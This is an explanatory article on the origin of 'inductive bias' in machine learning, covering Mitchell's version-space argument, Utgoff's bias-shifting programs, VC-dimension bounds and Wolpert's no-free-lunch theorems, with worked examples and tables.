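# The origin of "inductive bias" in machine learning: Mitchell, Utgoff and the no-free-lunch theorems

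## Why a learner needs bias: Mitchell's 1980 argument and 1997 definition

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learning program prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. A spam filter trained on a few thousand labelled emails could separate spam from other mail in an enormous number of ways that all fit those emails, so something has to determine which one it uses. That could be the form of rule the program can express, the order in which it tries rules, or a fact about email that a programmer wrote in. The term does not imply prejudice, and it is distinct from the bias of a statistical estimator, which is the difference between the estimator's average value and the true value.

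The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the concept of inductive bias its standard form in 1980, with a short argument that a learner without bias cannot generalize at all. Paul Utgoff, who worked with him at Rutgers University, then built programs that altered their own bias. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which compare learners across all possible problems. People in AI safety later took up the concept of inductive bias because the goals and values a system acquires in training also have to extend to situations outside its training data.

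Mitchell's argument concerns a simple kind of learning, in which a teacher labels some instances and the learner has to work out the concept. An instance is a case that needs a label, such as a day described by its weather. A concept is the set of instances whose correct label is "positive", such as the days on which a certain man enjoys his water sport. The learner's hypothesis space is the set of all concepts it can express. Its version space is the set of those concepts that agree with every example so far. The version space starts out as the whole hypothesis space and shrinks as the teacher labels more instances.

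Philosophers had identified this problem long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts David Hume's 1739 argument that no reasoning can justify inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic alone cannot rule out a change in the course of nature, and an appeal to experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added that even this assumption would not be enough, because every emerald examined so far is both green and "grue", his word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise.

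In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), a Rutgers technical report, Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from whether a generalization fits all the training examples. He located it in the language a learning program uses to state its generalizations, which fixes the hypothesis space, and in the procedure that searches that space. Gordon and desJardins quoted and broadened his definition in a 1995 survey, where they called the first representational bias and the second procedural bias.

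A programmer who chooses the language for a learner's rules, perhaps for convenience, can rule out nearly every concept before the learner sees an example. Suppose that five yes-or-no features describe each instance, which makes 2^5 = 32 possible instances. Any subset of these is a concept, so there are 2^32 concepts, a little over four billion. If the learner can express only conjunctions, such as "has feature 1 and lacks feature 4", then each feature is either required, forbidden or ignored. That gives 3^5 = 243 rules, enough to express about one concept in 18 million.

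The obvious remedy is to let the learner express every concept. Mitchell's argument is that this remedy destroys the learner.

### Four instances, sixteen concepts

Take two features, sky (sunny or rainy) and wind (strong or light). There are four kinds of day and 2^4 = 16 subsets of them, and the learner can express all sixteen. The teacher labels the sunny day with light wind positive and the rainy day with strong wind negative. Each label eliminates half of the concepts still standing, so four survive:

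| Surviving concept | Sunny, strong wind | Rainy, light wind |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sunny day with light wind | no | no |
| Every sunny day | yes | no |
| Every day with light wind | no | yes |
| Every day except the rainy one with strong wind | yes | yes |

Each unseen day is classified as positive by two of the four remaining concepts and as negative by the other two. Labeling one of these days does not help the learner classify the other. If the teacher labels the sunny day with strong wind positive, two concepts remain, and one classifies the last day as positive while the other classifies it as negative. The learner can classify that day only if the teacher labels it too.

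The split would also be even with larger numbers. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, the second chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, sketches the reason and leaves the full proof as an exercise. Let the hypothesis space contain every subset of the instances, and let x be an instance that the teacher has not labelled. For any concept h in the version space, let h′ be the concept that differs from h only in its label on x. The hypothesis space contains h′ because it contains every subset. Since x is not among the training examples, h′ agrees with all of them, so it is in the version space too. Changing the label on x again gives back h, so the version space divides into pairs, each with one concept that labels x positive and one that labels it negative. Exactly half the concepts in the version space therefore label x positive, whatever the training examples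 are and however many there are.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth make the same point in terms of bits in *Limitations*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. A concept is a string of bits, one for each possible instance. A training set of n different instances fixes n of the bits and leaves the rest free.

A learner that can express only conjunctions has three surviving concepts after the first two labels rather than four, because "sunny or light wind" is not a conjunction. After the third label only "every sunny day" is left, so the learner labels the rainy day with light wind negative without having seen one. It can make this prediction from the same examples because no rival concept remains.

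When a learner's version space still holds several concepts, it might classify a new instance only if they all agree, or it might take a vote. If it requires agreement, Mitchell's argument holds regardless of which concepts are likelier. With every subset of the instances available as a concept, the remaining concepts never all agree on an unseen instance, so the learner can classify only instances the teacher has already labelled. If it takes a vote, the result is a tie, but only because every concept counts equally. Giving some concepts more weight could break the tie, but such weights are a basis for choosing other than consistency with the examples, which is what Mitchell means by a bias. Equal weights are also a choice, and the main dispute over the no-free-lunch theorems is how natural that choice is. The argument is stronger for the learner that requires agreement, and that case is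 enough for Mitchell's conclusion.

The argument also challenges what the 1997 chapter calls the fundamental assumption of inductive learning, that any hypothesis which fits a large enough set of training examples well will also fit unobserved examples well. This is false if every subset of the instances is available as a hypothesis. If a concept fits the training data, flipping its label on every unseen instance gives another concept that fits equally well, and at least one of the two must do badly on the unseen instances. The assumption can hold only for a learner that has already excluded most concepts or ranked them low.

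None of this tells a programmer which bias to choose. Mitchell listed five classes that he thought useful:

- factual knowledge of the domain, such as the laws of chemistry for a program that studies molecules;
- the intended use of the generalizations, since a program whose false alarms are expensive has reason to prefer narrow concepts;
- knowledge about the source of the training data, for instance that a teacher picked the examples with care;
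- a preference for simplicity and generality;
- analogy with generalizations that the program learned earlier.

The preference for simple rules is the only one of these biases that doesn't draw on information about the task, its setting or related tasks. With the others, one can ask whether that information is true.

### Bias as a missing premise

By 1997 Mitchell had a sharper definition. A learner's answers about new instances do not follow logically from its training data. So ask what one would have to add to the data to make them follow. Write D for the training data, x for a new instance and L(x, D) for the label that the learner L gives to x after training on D. A set of assertions B counts as the inductive bias of L if it contains nothing superfluous and if the following holds, whatever the target concept, the training examples and the new instance may be:

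(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D)

where ∧ means "and" and ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows by deduction from what stands on the left. On this definition the bias is the missing premise that would turn the learner's guesses into proofs.

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses a running example called EnjoySport, in which the learner has to find out on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes describe a day. Sky has three possible values and the other five have two each, so there are 3 × 2^5 = 96 possible days and 2^96 possible concepts, or sets of days, which is roughly 8 × 10^28. The learner can express only conjunctions, in which each attribute either has a required value or does not matter. That allows 4 × 3^5 = 972 concepts, plus the one that contains no days, for a total of 973. The teacher supplies four examples.

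| Attribute | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | sunny | sunny | rainy | sunny |
| Air | warm | warm | cold | warm |
| Humidity | normal | high | high | high |
| Wind | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Water | warm | warm | warm | cool |
| Forecast | same | same | change | change |
| Enjoys sport | yes | yes | no | yes |

Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm represents the version space by storing only the most specific and most general concepts that still fit the examples, since every other member lies between them. A positive example widens the specific end just enough to include the new day, and a negative example narrows the general end just enough to exclude it. After Day 1, the specific end describes exactly that day. Day 2 differs only in humidity, so humidity is dropped from the description. Day 3, a negative example, narrows the general end from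 "every day" to three candidates, which are sunny days, days with warm air, and days with an unchanged forecast. Day 4 is a good day with a changing forecast, so it eliminates the third candidate and removes water and forecast from the specific end.

Six concepts are left. The most specific is "sunny, warm air and strong wind", the two most general are "sunny" and "warm air", and the other three lie in between. In the version Mitchell analyses, the algorithm labels a new day only if all six give it the same label.

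Those labels become deductions if we add one premise, that the hypothesis space contains the target concept. Since the training labels are correct, a target in the hypothesis space agrees with all of them and therefore belongs to the version space. If every member of the version space gives the new day the same label, the target does too, which proves the label correct. A theorem prover given the same examples and this premise would return the same answers as candidate elimination in every case. The premise appears nowhere in the algorithm's code. Mitchell remarks that in a sense it exists "only in the eye of us beholders", though it is perfectly well defined.

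When the premise is true, the learner needs far fewer labels. Once it has seen one positive day, each of the six attributes either matters or does not, so 2^6 = 64 conjunctions remain. The learner can find the right one by asking about six more days, each differing from the first in one attribute, so seven labels are enough to classify all 96 days. A learner that allows all 2^96 concepts also halves its version space with each question, but it needs 96 questions.

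When the premise is false, the learner can be wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose Aldo enjoys his sport whenever the sky is sunny or cloudy, which no conjunction can express. The learner is given a sunny day labeled "yes" and an otherwise identical rainy day labeled "no". Every conjunction that fits both examples requires a sunny sky, so every hypothesis in the version space wrongly labels an otherwise identical cloudy day "no". If the teacher then supplies the correct label for the cloudy day, the version space becomes empty, and the learner can detect that something is wrong. Noisy labels could also empty the version space, even if the target were in the hypothesis space.

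Mitchell also uses the definition to compare learners by how much they assume. The rote learner has no inductive bias. It stores its examples and labels a new instance only if it finds it among them. Candidate elimination assumes that the target is in the hypothesis space. The Find-S algorithm starts from the concept that contains no days, widens it just enough to include each positive example, and uses the result to label everything. It shares candidate elimination's assumption and also assumes that an instance is negative unless what the learner knows implies otherwise. Here is how the three would treat four new days after the training above.

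| New day | Rote learner | Candidate elimination | Find-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sunny, warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, cool water, forecast change | no answer | yes | yes |
| B: rainy, cold air, normal humidity, light wind, warm water, forecast same | no answer | no | no |
| C: sunny, warm air, normal humidity, light wind, warm water, forecast same | no answer | no answer (3 of 6 concepts for "yes") | no |
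| D: sunny, cold air, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, forecast same | no answer | no answer (2 of 6 for "yes") | no |

The stronger the bias, the more days get an answer. Whether the extra answers are correct depends entirely on whether the extra assumption is.

Find-S fits the definition less well than the other two. After the first three training days, its concept still requires warm water, so it labels day A negative. After the fourth, it labels day A positive, although it has been told nothing about day A. In ordinary deduction, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so no fixed, consistent set of assertions can yield both answers. Mitchell concedes in a footnote that the second assumption involves default reasoning, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. The 1997 definition works well for a learner that rules concepts out, but the looser 1980 wording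 better fits one that only prefers some concepts to others.

### Ruling out and ranking

Dietterich describes this difference in *Machine Learning*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Computer Science*, as one between "restricted hypothesis space bias" and "preference bias". The first, or restriction bias, excludes some hypotheses altogether, as the limit to conjunctions does in EnjoySport, while a preference bias ranks hypotheses without excluding any.

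The usual example of a preference bias is ID3, an algorithm that learns decision trees, which are flow charts that classify an instance by testing one attribute after another. A decision tree can represent any concept, so ID3's hypothesis space contains every subset of the instances, the same space in which the unbiased learner could not generalize. Mitchell (1997) nevertheless writes "Unbiased? Not really" in the slides that accompany the textbook, because ID3 prefers short trees and trees that test the most informative attributes first. In terms of the proof above, h and h′ both fit the training examples, but ID3 selects the one it ranks higher.

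Teachers of the subject tend to recommend preferences over restrictions. Riddle (1999) calls a preference bias "more desirable" in course notes on decision trees, and *Decision Tree Learning*, another set of notes on Mitchell's book, agrees but adds that some systems have both kinds. The advantage of a preference is that enough data can overturn it, whereas no amount of data will let a learner find a concept it cannot express. But without a restriction, the learner has a larger space to search. ID3 searches it greedily, without revisiting earlier choices, so it may not return the shortest tree, and the shortcuts in its search become part of its bias.

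Restrictions also have something in their favour that one can calculate. Dietterich presents a theorem by Blumer and colleagues about a learner that finds a hypothesis consistent with m random examples. The chance that this hypothesis has an error rate above ε is less than δ, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + ln |H|)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the space and the error rate refers to fresh draws from the same source as the examples. Take 20 yes-or-no features, an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of failure. For conjunctions, |H| is 3^20 and about 250 examples are enough. For all subsets, |H| is 2 to the power of 2^20, and the formula asks for some 7.3 million examples, in a world that contains only about a million different instances. It is an upper bound, so a learner might get by with fewer. Still, a guarantee that asks for seven times as many examples as there are things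 to learn about is not much of a guarantee.

A preference for simplicity raises a problem close to Goodman's, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. Poole and Mackworth describe the same eight cases in two vocabularies, each of which distinguishes all eight. One uses three yes-or-no variables x, y and z. The other uses a, b and c, where a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b is true when exactly one of x and y is, and c is true when exactly one of y and z is. The concept "a" is a single variable in the second vocabulary but needs a large decision tree in the first. The reverse translation has the same form, since y is true when an odd number of a, b and c are, so the definitions give no reason to treat x, y and z as the real variables and the others as contrived. Poole and Mackworth are fairly relaxed about this because, they argue, languages evolved to be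 useful and people usually choose a representation of their data in which simple rules work well. That seems a fair description of practice, but it means that whoever chose the representation supplied part of the bias.

The same applies, more severely, to a restriction, because a learner whose language cannot express the concept will never learn it, however long it trains. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) considered this the fundamental weakness of existing methods and proposed that the program itself extend its language when it cannot express the concept.

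## Programs that change their own bias: Utgoff's work

A program that extends its own language has to detect that the language is inadequate and then choose what to add. Utgoff and Mitchell worked on both problems for learners whose bias lies entirely in their language. They called a bias stronger if it leaves fewer hypotheses to consider, and more appropriate if it leads the learner to more correct answers about new instances. Adding a term to the language weakens the bias and is meant to make it more appropriate.

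By 1986 Utgoff was using "correct" as the counterpart of "strong". Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, report that he defined a bias as correct if the hypothesis space contains the target concept, and incorrect otherwise. This is clearer than "appropriate", but very easy to satisfy. A hypothesis space that contains every subset of the instances is always correct, but a learner that uses it cannot generalize at all. An incorrect bias may still give the right answer for nearly every instance if the space contains a hypothesis close to the target. Correctness is therefore of little use without strength. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, says that a bias should be both strong and correct, and that if it is going to be incorrect, it should be weak.

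An empty version space tells the program that its language may need to change. Utgoff and Mitchell state that it proves the language inadequate only if the teacher labelled every example correctly. Otherwise, the program might change an adequate language to fit a labelling error.

### The missing term "odd integer"

Utgoff and Mitchell's example comes from calculus. The instances are integrals, and the concept is the set of integrals that a particular sequence of steps will solve. For cos⁷ x the sequence runs like this:

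1. ∫ cos⁷ x dx
2. ∫ cos⁶ x · cos x dx, after splitting off one factor
3. ∫ (cos² x)³ · cos x dx
4. ∫ (1 − sin² x)³ · cos x dx
5. ∫ (1 − u²)³ du, where u = sin x
6. ∫ (1 − 3u² + 3u⁴ − u⁶) du

The last line is a polynomial, which is easy to integrate. The same steps work for cos⁵ x but fail for cos⁶ x. Splitting off one cosine from cos⁶ x leaves cos⁵ x, which is (cos² x)^(5/2), so the substitution gives (1 − u²)^(5/2), which does not multiply out into a polynomial.

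The learner therefore has two positive examples, with exponents 5 and 7, and one negative example, with exponent 6. Its language has terms for individual numbers, for integers and for real numbers, but none that covers 5 and 7 without also covering 6. The version space is empty, so the program needs a new term.

Utgoff and Mitchell consider two ways to find a new term. The "syntactic" method combines existing terms with "and", "or" and "not", and might produce "5 or 7" or "any integer except 6". The "analytic" method examines why the solution worked. It starts from the last line, which meets the program's definition of a solvable integral, and works backward, determining what each earlier line must have looked like for the next step to lead to the line after it.

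Multiplying out gives a polynomial if the line before it was a polynomial raised to a whole power. The substitution u = sin x gives such a line if the integrand was a whole power of a polynomial in some function f(x), multiplied by the derivative f′(x). Carried back through the remaining steps to the first line, the requirement is that the integral have the form ∫ cosᶜ x dx, where c is a real number and (c − 1)/2 is an integer. In other words, c is an odd integer. (Taken literally, this also admits −1, for which the multiplying out fails, so "positive odd integer" would be safer.)

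All three proposals fit the three examples. They disagree about the next two exponents:

| Proposed term | cos⁸ x | cos⁹ x |
|---|---|---|
| "5 or 7" | no | no |
| "any integer except 6" | yes | yes |
| "odd integer" | no | yes |

Only "odd integer" gets both right. The program could not have learned this from the examples, so Mitchell's 1980 argument also applies to the choice of a language. Utgoff and Mitchell's program would compare the proposals by how reliable their sources are, whether several sources agree, and how strong the justification is. Here the analysis has shown that an odd exponent is sufficient for the method to work, and "odd integer" is more general than "5 or 7", so the program would prefer it. Utgoff and Mitchell also suggest that a program could generate a further instance and ask the teacher to label it. This might work well here, since labels for cos⁸ x and cos⁹ x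 would rule out all but one of the proposals in the table.

The program must still place the new term in the existing hierarchy of terms, which runs from general to specific. This is simple for combinations of existing terms. For example, "trigonometric function other than tangent" goes below "trigonometric function" and above everything that was already below that term, except tangent. "Odd integer" is harder. Its definition begins with a real number c, so it clearly belongs under "real number", but the program needs some arithmetic to infer that every such c is also an integer. If the program places "odd integer" beside "integer" instead of below it, the term still has the right definition, and Utgoff and Mitchell note that a learner can sometimes use it anyway. But a learner that generalizes by moving up the hierarchy would then go from "odd integer" straight to "real number", skipping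 "integer".

### From a hand-worked example to STABB

Utgoff and Mitchell worked out the cosine example by hand. The program came with Utgoff's 1984 doctoral thesis, which became the book *Machine Learning of Inductive Bias* (Utgoff, 1986). The book presents the program, STABB ("Shift To A Better Bias"), together with LEX, a program that learned from practice problems when to apply each step of integration. STABB's method, called RTA, has three steps: recommend, translate, assimilate. The program first specifies which instances belong to the new concept, then translates that specification into the language, and finally places the new term in the hierarchy. STABB has two procedures for making recommendations, and the book gives experiments and a worked trace for each. One is constraint back-propagation, the backward reasoning of the cosine example. It is unrelated to the back-propagation that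 trains neural networks, though both work backwards. The other is "least disjunction", which puts the syntactic approach into practice by joining as few existing descriptions as necessary with "or".

Least disjunction needs no theory of the subject, but it can only recombine what the language already contains, so it would never produce "odd integer". Constraint back-propagation can produce a radically new term, but it needs a correct account of what each step does and of what counts as success. Calculus, unlike most subjects, supplies both, but Utgoff and Mitchell thought that even there the analysis was generally too difficult for a program to rely on it alone. Schlimmer (1987), in *Learning and Representation Change*, credits them with being "perhaps the first" to address the restrictions that a representation imposes.

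A program that defines new terms in a fixed grammar also faces the original problem again, because it can add only terms that the grammar can define. The substitution in line 5, for instance, depends on one expression being the derivative of another. If the grammar could not express that relation, the program could not define a term that depends on it.

### Does knowledge replace bias?

The analytic half of this work grew into a research programme called explanation-based learning, in which a program generalizes from a single example by proving why it is an example. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, illustrate this with a box that sits safely on an end table. The program starts with the rules that a lighter object can safely be stacked on a heavier one, that weight is volume times density, and that an end table weighs 5 units by default. It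 proves that the box is safe, discards details the proof did not use, such as the colours, and keeps the general rule that an object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

Mitchell and colleagues contrast explanation-based methods, which rely on domain knowledge, with methods that need an inductive bias. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, sees domain knowledge as itself a kind of bias, with the advantage that an expert can read and check it before the program sees any examples. Ellman is right by Mitchell's own 1980 definition, since Mitchell included factual knowledge in his list of useful biases. The box example also suggests that the disagreement is mostly about words, because the rule is only as good as the assumption that end tables weigh 5 units, and the programmer supplied that assumption.

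These publications also show when the phrase "inductive bias" entered print. Mitchell's 1980 report uses only "bias", and so does the 1982 paper, even though its title contains the words "bias for inductive concept learning". Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli use "inductive bias", citing the 1980 report for it, in a paper that their journal received on 1 August 1985 and published in 1986. Utgoff's book, published on 30 June 1986, has the phrase in its title, but his chapter of the same year, *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, keeps the older wording. By May 1987 Ellman was referring to "the problem of inductive bias" as an established issue and attributing it to Mitchell. The phrase was therefore in use by 1986, both at Rutgers and elsewhere, but these publications don't settle who used it first.

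### Measuring strength

The terms "strong" and "weak" only compare one bias with another. Counting the hypotheses a bias allows gives a number, which the bound that Dietterich presents converts into a number of examples. For an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, the 973 hypotheses of EnjoySport require 99 random examples. The space of all 2^96 concepts requires 696, though only 96 distinct days exist. If all days were equally likely, it would take about 494 random draws on average to see every one, leaving no unseen days to generalize to.

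Counting hypotheses does not work when an attribute is continuous, because there are then infinitely many of them. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, instead used the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the number of instances in the largest set that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Suppose the only attribute is size and every hypothesis is an interval, such as "between 5 and 12". For any two different sizes, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and some interval contains only the first or only the second. But with three different sizes, no interval contains the smallest and the largest without the middle one. The dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals.

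A lower VC dimension means a stronger bias. Labelling d instances in every possible way takes at least 2^d hypotheses, so the 973 hypotheses of EnjoySport have a VC dimension of at most 9, while the space of all subsets of the 96 instances has a VC dimension of 96.

Haussler's measure also works for preferences, which are harder to count. He took the dimension of only those hypotheses that a learner will explore, given the number of examples and the complexity of the target. For example, two learners might both use conjunctions over n attributes. One returns the most specific conjunction that fits, and Haussler's bound on the examples it needs grows at least in proportion to n. The other returns the fitting conjunction with the fewest terms, and its bound grows only with the logarithm of n if the target has few terms. A preference for short rules therefore greatly reduces this bound when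 most attributes are irrelevant.

But finding the shortest conjunction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Haussler instead used a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the term that eliminates the most remaining negative examples. If the target has p terms and there are m examples, the procedure uses at most about p ln m + 1 terms, and the guarantee is nearly as good as for the shortest conjunction.

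All these guarantees assume that the target is a conjunction. The dimension measures only how strong a bias is, so a learner with the wrong bias can also have a low dimension.

### The rule that shifts the bias

Utgoff's approach starts with a strong bias and weakens it when it fails. This order is practical because an empty version space shows that the bias needs to change, and a language that can express nearly everything hardly ever produces one. Turney argues for the opposite order, from weak to strong. He models it on the Baldwin effect in evolution, in which animals first learn a useful behaviour and later generations have it as an instinct. Learning is flexible but takes time and energy, so in a stable environment instinct eventually replaces it. Turney's evidence is a simulation he built expressly to illustrate the point, so it is more a suggestion for designers than a test of Utgoff's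 method. Gordon's program PREDICTOR moved in both directions, strengthening its bias whenever it could and weakening it as little as possible when it had to.

A program that changes its own bias needs a way to decide when to change it and what to change it to. Gordon and desJardins divide the work into tiers. The bottom tier searches for a hypothesis, the next searches for a bias, and a third can search for a better way to search for biases. They knew of no system with more than three tiers, though the only obstacle to a fourth is the amount of computation it would need. They concede that "a bias shifting system is itself just another bias", and defend the tiers mainly as good engineering, because separate tiers make a system easier to debug and to supply with expert knowledge.

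The cosine example shows why the concession is unavoidable. If two programs start with the same language and the same three examples, but one extends its language by disjunction and the other by analysis, they will disagree about cos⁹ x. The programs differ only in their extension rules, so the rule is itself a bias in Mitchell's sense.

Such rules can also miss changes that a target requires. Schlimmer's program STAGGER altered its language by dividing a numerical attribute into ranges. It found the right ranges in all ten runs when the target was "red, and between 5 and 15 in size", but could not find them when the target was "red, or between 5 and 15 in size, but not both", because it judged each possible dividing line without regard to colour.

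Adding another tier to choose the extension rule moves the problem up a level, and the tiers have to end somewhere. In the cosine example they end in the rules of calculus and a definition of "solvable", which is a very good place to stop. Elsewhere they end in a programmer's judgement about what kinds of problem the program will be used on. Turney accepts that programs that shift their bias do not escape the no-free-lunch theorems, but reports that in experiments they have done well under a wider range of real-world conditions than programs with a fixed bias. Both can be true if the problems people give to programs are a small and unusual part of all possible problems.

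## The no-free-lunch theorems: what they prove and what they assume

Mitchell's argument is about a learner with no bias, while the no-free-lunch theorems compare the average performance of all learners, including strongly biased ones, over every possible target. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify expecting a learner that reproduces its training data to do well on other data. Schaffer presented a similar result in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), under which a learner that does well in some situations must do equally badly in others. Wolpert gave the fullest early treatment in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He credits the name "no free lunch" to Haussler.

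The simplest version has two labels and 0/1 loss, which means that a wrong label costs one point and a right label costs nothing. Suppose that all possible targets are equally likely and that the training set leaves out at least one instance. Then, for every learner,

expected off-training-set error = 1/2

where off-training-set error is the share of wrong answers on instances that were not in the training data. Most of learning theory instead counts errors on fresh draws from the same source, which may include instances the learner has already seen. A learner can do well on those by memory alone, and Wolpert wanted to separate memory from generalization.

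The proof starts by choosing a target at random, with all targets equally likely. This is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each instance and labeling the instance positive if the coin lands heads. The training data show the results of some of the flips. Because the flips are independent, these results carry no information about the others, and each unseen instance is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen instance, it has a 1/2 chance of being wrong. Averaging over all unseen instances, and then over all training sets, therefore also gives 1/2.

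Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oats will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how they were on earlier days. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A learner is a rule that gives a guess for each of the seven records it might have before a breakfast (nothing yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT or NN), so there are 2^7 = 128 learners. One learner guesses "tasty" on the first day and then guesses that each day will be like the day before. Another also starts with "tasty" but then guesses that each day will be the opposite of the day before.

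| History | Wrong guesses, "same as yesterday" | Wrong guesses, "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both learners have an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, as do the other 126. For any learner, exactly one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit. We can construct that history day by day, making the outcome for the oats match the learner's guess for a hit and differ from it for a miss. Of the eight patterns, one has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

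Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention a precursor, Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" from 1969, which applies the same sort of counting to similarity. If every subset of the instances counts as a property, any two instances share equally many properties. For example, sky and wind give four kinds of day and sixteen concepts, and any two kinds of day share exactly four of those concepts. By this count, an ugly duckling resembles an ordinary duckling as much as two ordinary ducklings resemble each other, unless someone decides that some properties matter more than others.

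### What this adds to Mitchell

Mitchell showed that a learner needs some bias, but not whether one bias could be best for all purposes. The no-free-lunch theorem rules that out when all target functions have equal weight. Under that weighting, a learner that prefers short decision trees has the same average off-training-set error as one that prefers long ones, and neither does better than random guessing. Unlike Mitchell's argument, the theorem depends on the equal weighting.

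The theorem is also consistent with the bound by Blumer and colleagues, under which about 250 random examples suffice for a learner that fits conjunctions over 20 yes-or-no features, whatever the target is. If the labels are coin flips, the chance that any of the 3^20 conjunctions fits 250 different instances is at most 3^20/2^250, or about 2 in 10^66. The learner therefore almost never finds a conjunction that fits, so the guarantee almost never applies. If it does find one, that conjunction will still be wrong on about half of the unseen instances on average. Wolpert concluded that a low training error, a low VC dimension and a large training set are not enough to infer that the off-training-set error is probably small. The inference also needs some assumption about which targets are likely.

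### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. A scientist holds back part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, checks its predictions on the part held back, and repeats this with other parts. The scientist then picks the candidate with the fewest errors. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a second scientist who follows the same steps but picks the candidate with the most errors. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each scientist's procedure is a rule that turns training data into predictions. The theorem therefore applies to both procedures, and their predictions are equally accurate on average.

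Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives a small example with two candidate predictors. For every unseen instance, one predicts the label that was more common in the training data, and the other predicts the less common label. If the target gives all instances the same label, cross-validation always chooses the right predictor and anti-cross-validation always chooses the wrong one.

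Wolpert remarks that it is difficult to produce targets for which anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation, but with these two candidates a shuffled deck of cards provides one. Let the instances be positions in the deck and the labels be red and black. Suppose the learner sees 20 cards, 14 red and 6 black. When it leaves out one card at a time, the "more common" rule gets 14 of 20 right, so cross-validation chooses that rule and predicts red for the other 32 cards. Of those, 20 are black, so cross-validation makes 20 mistakes, while anti-cross-validation predicts black and makes 12. A learner that sees 20 cards and uses cross-validation in this way never gets more than half of the rest right. Applied to all 52 cards, either rule would be wrong about 26, so the difference appears only in off-training-set error.

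Nobody would use anti-cross-validation in practice, and Wolpert does not suggest it. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific habit of testing theories on new data, and points out that the prior that would justify cross-validation is very hard to write down. *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation* (Zhu and Rohwer, 1996) analysed numerical examples in which cross-validation does badly. *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation* (Goutte, 1997) replied that a stricter use of it can give the expected results on simple examples. The theorem allows cross-validation to do well or badly on any particular problem.

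The tie depends on the loss function. With 0/1 loss, every guess has the same set of possible losses. But if the labels are 0, 1 and 2, all equally likely, and the loss is the squared difference between guess and label, guessing 1 gives an average loss of 2/3, while guessing 0 or 2 gives 5/3. A learner that always guesses 1 therefore has an advantage without learning anything from data. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert observed that even with such losses, any learner does only as well on average as a randomized version of itself.

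In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved a counterpart for search. A search algorithm looks for a good value of an unknown function by choosing points to evaluate, instead of predicting labels at unseen points.

### The dispute over equal weights

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that adding up performance over all targets, without regard to how probable each one is, is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. In such a universe, they wrote, "learning is impossible". The proof supports their argument, because it treats the unseen labels as fair coin flips. This assumes that nothing the learner has seen is informative about what it hasn't seen, so learners do no better than chance.

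Putting equal weights on all histories is itself an assumption about the world. Over 1,000 days of oatmeal, it implies a probability of more than 99% that the oats will be tasty on between 450 and 550 of them. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects to this and prefers equal weights on the possible *frequencies* of tasty days. That prior makes learning possible, and after n tasty days in a row, the next has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being tasty. Wolpert answers that statistical physics uses equal weights for patterns, not frequencies, and is supported by thousands of experiments. Those experiments are a good reason to use such weights for the spins in a magnet, but a much weaker reason to use them for spam filters.

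His more general answer, already in the 1996 paper, is to average over priors as well. Anyone who rejects equal weights must prefer some other prior, and "as many" priors favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A. The proof uses symmetry to show that the average of all priors gives each target the same weight. With two possible targets, for example, a prior is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of one of them, and the average of all such numbers is 1/2. A learner's error averaged over all priors is therefore its error under equal weights, which is 1/2.

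Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only raises the same problem again, because Wolpert would also have to justify giving equal weight to all priors. This seems right, because in the proof, averaging over priors gives back the uniform prior. Someone who doubted the uniform prior therefore has no new reason to accept the average over priors.

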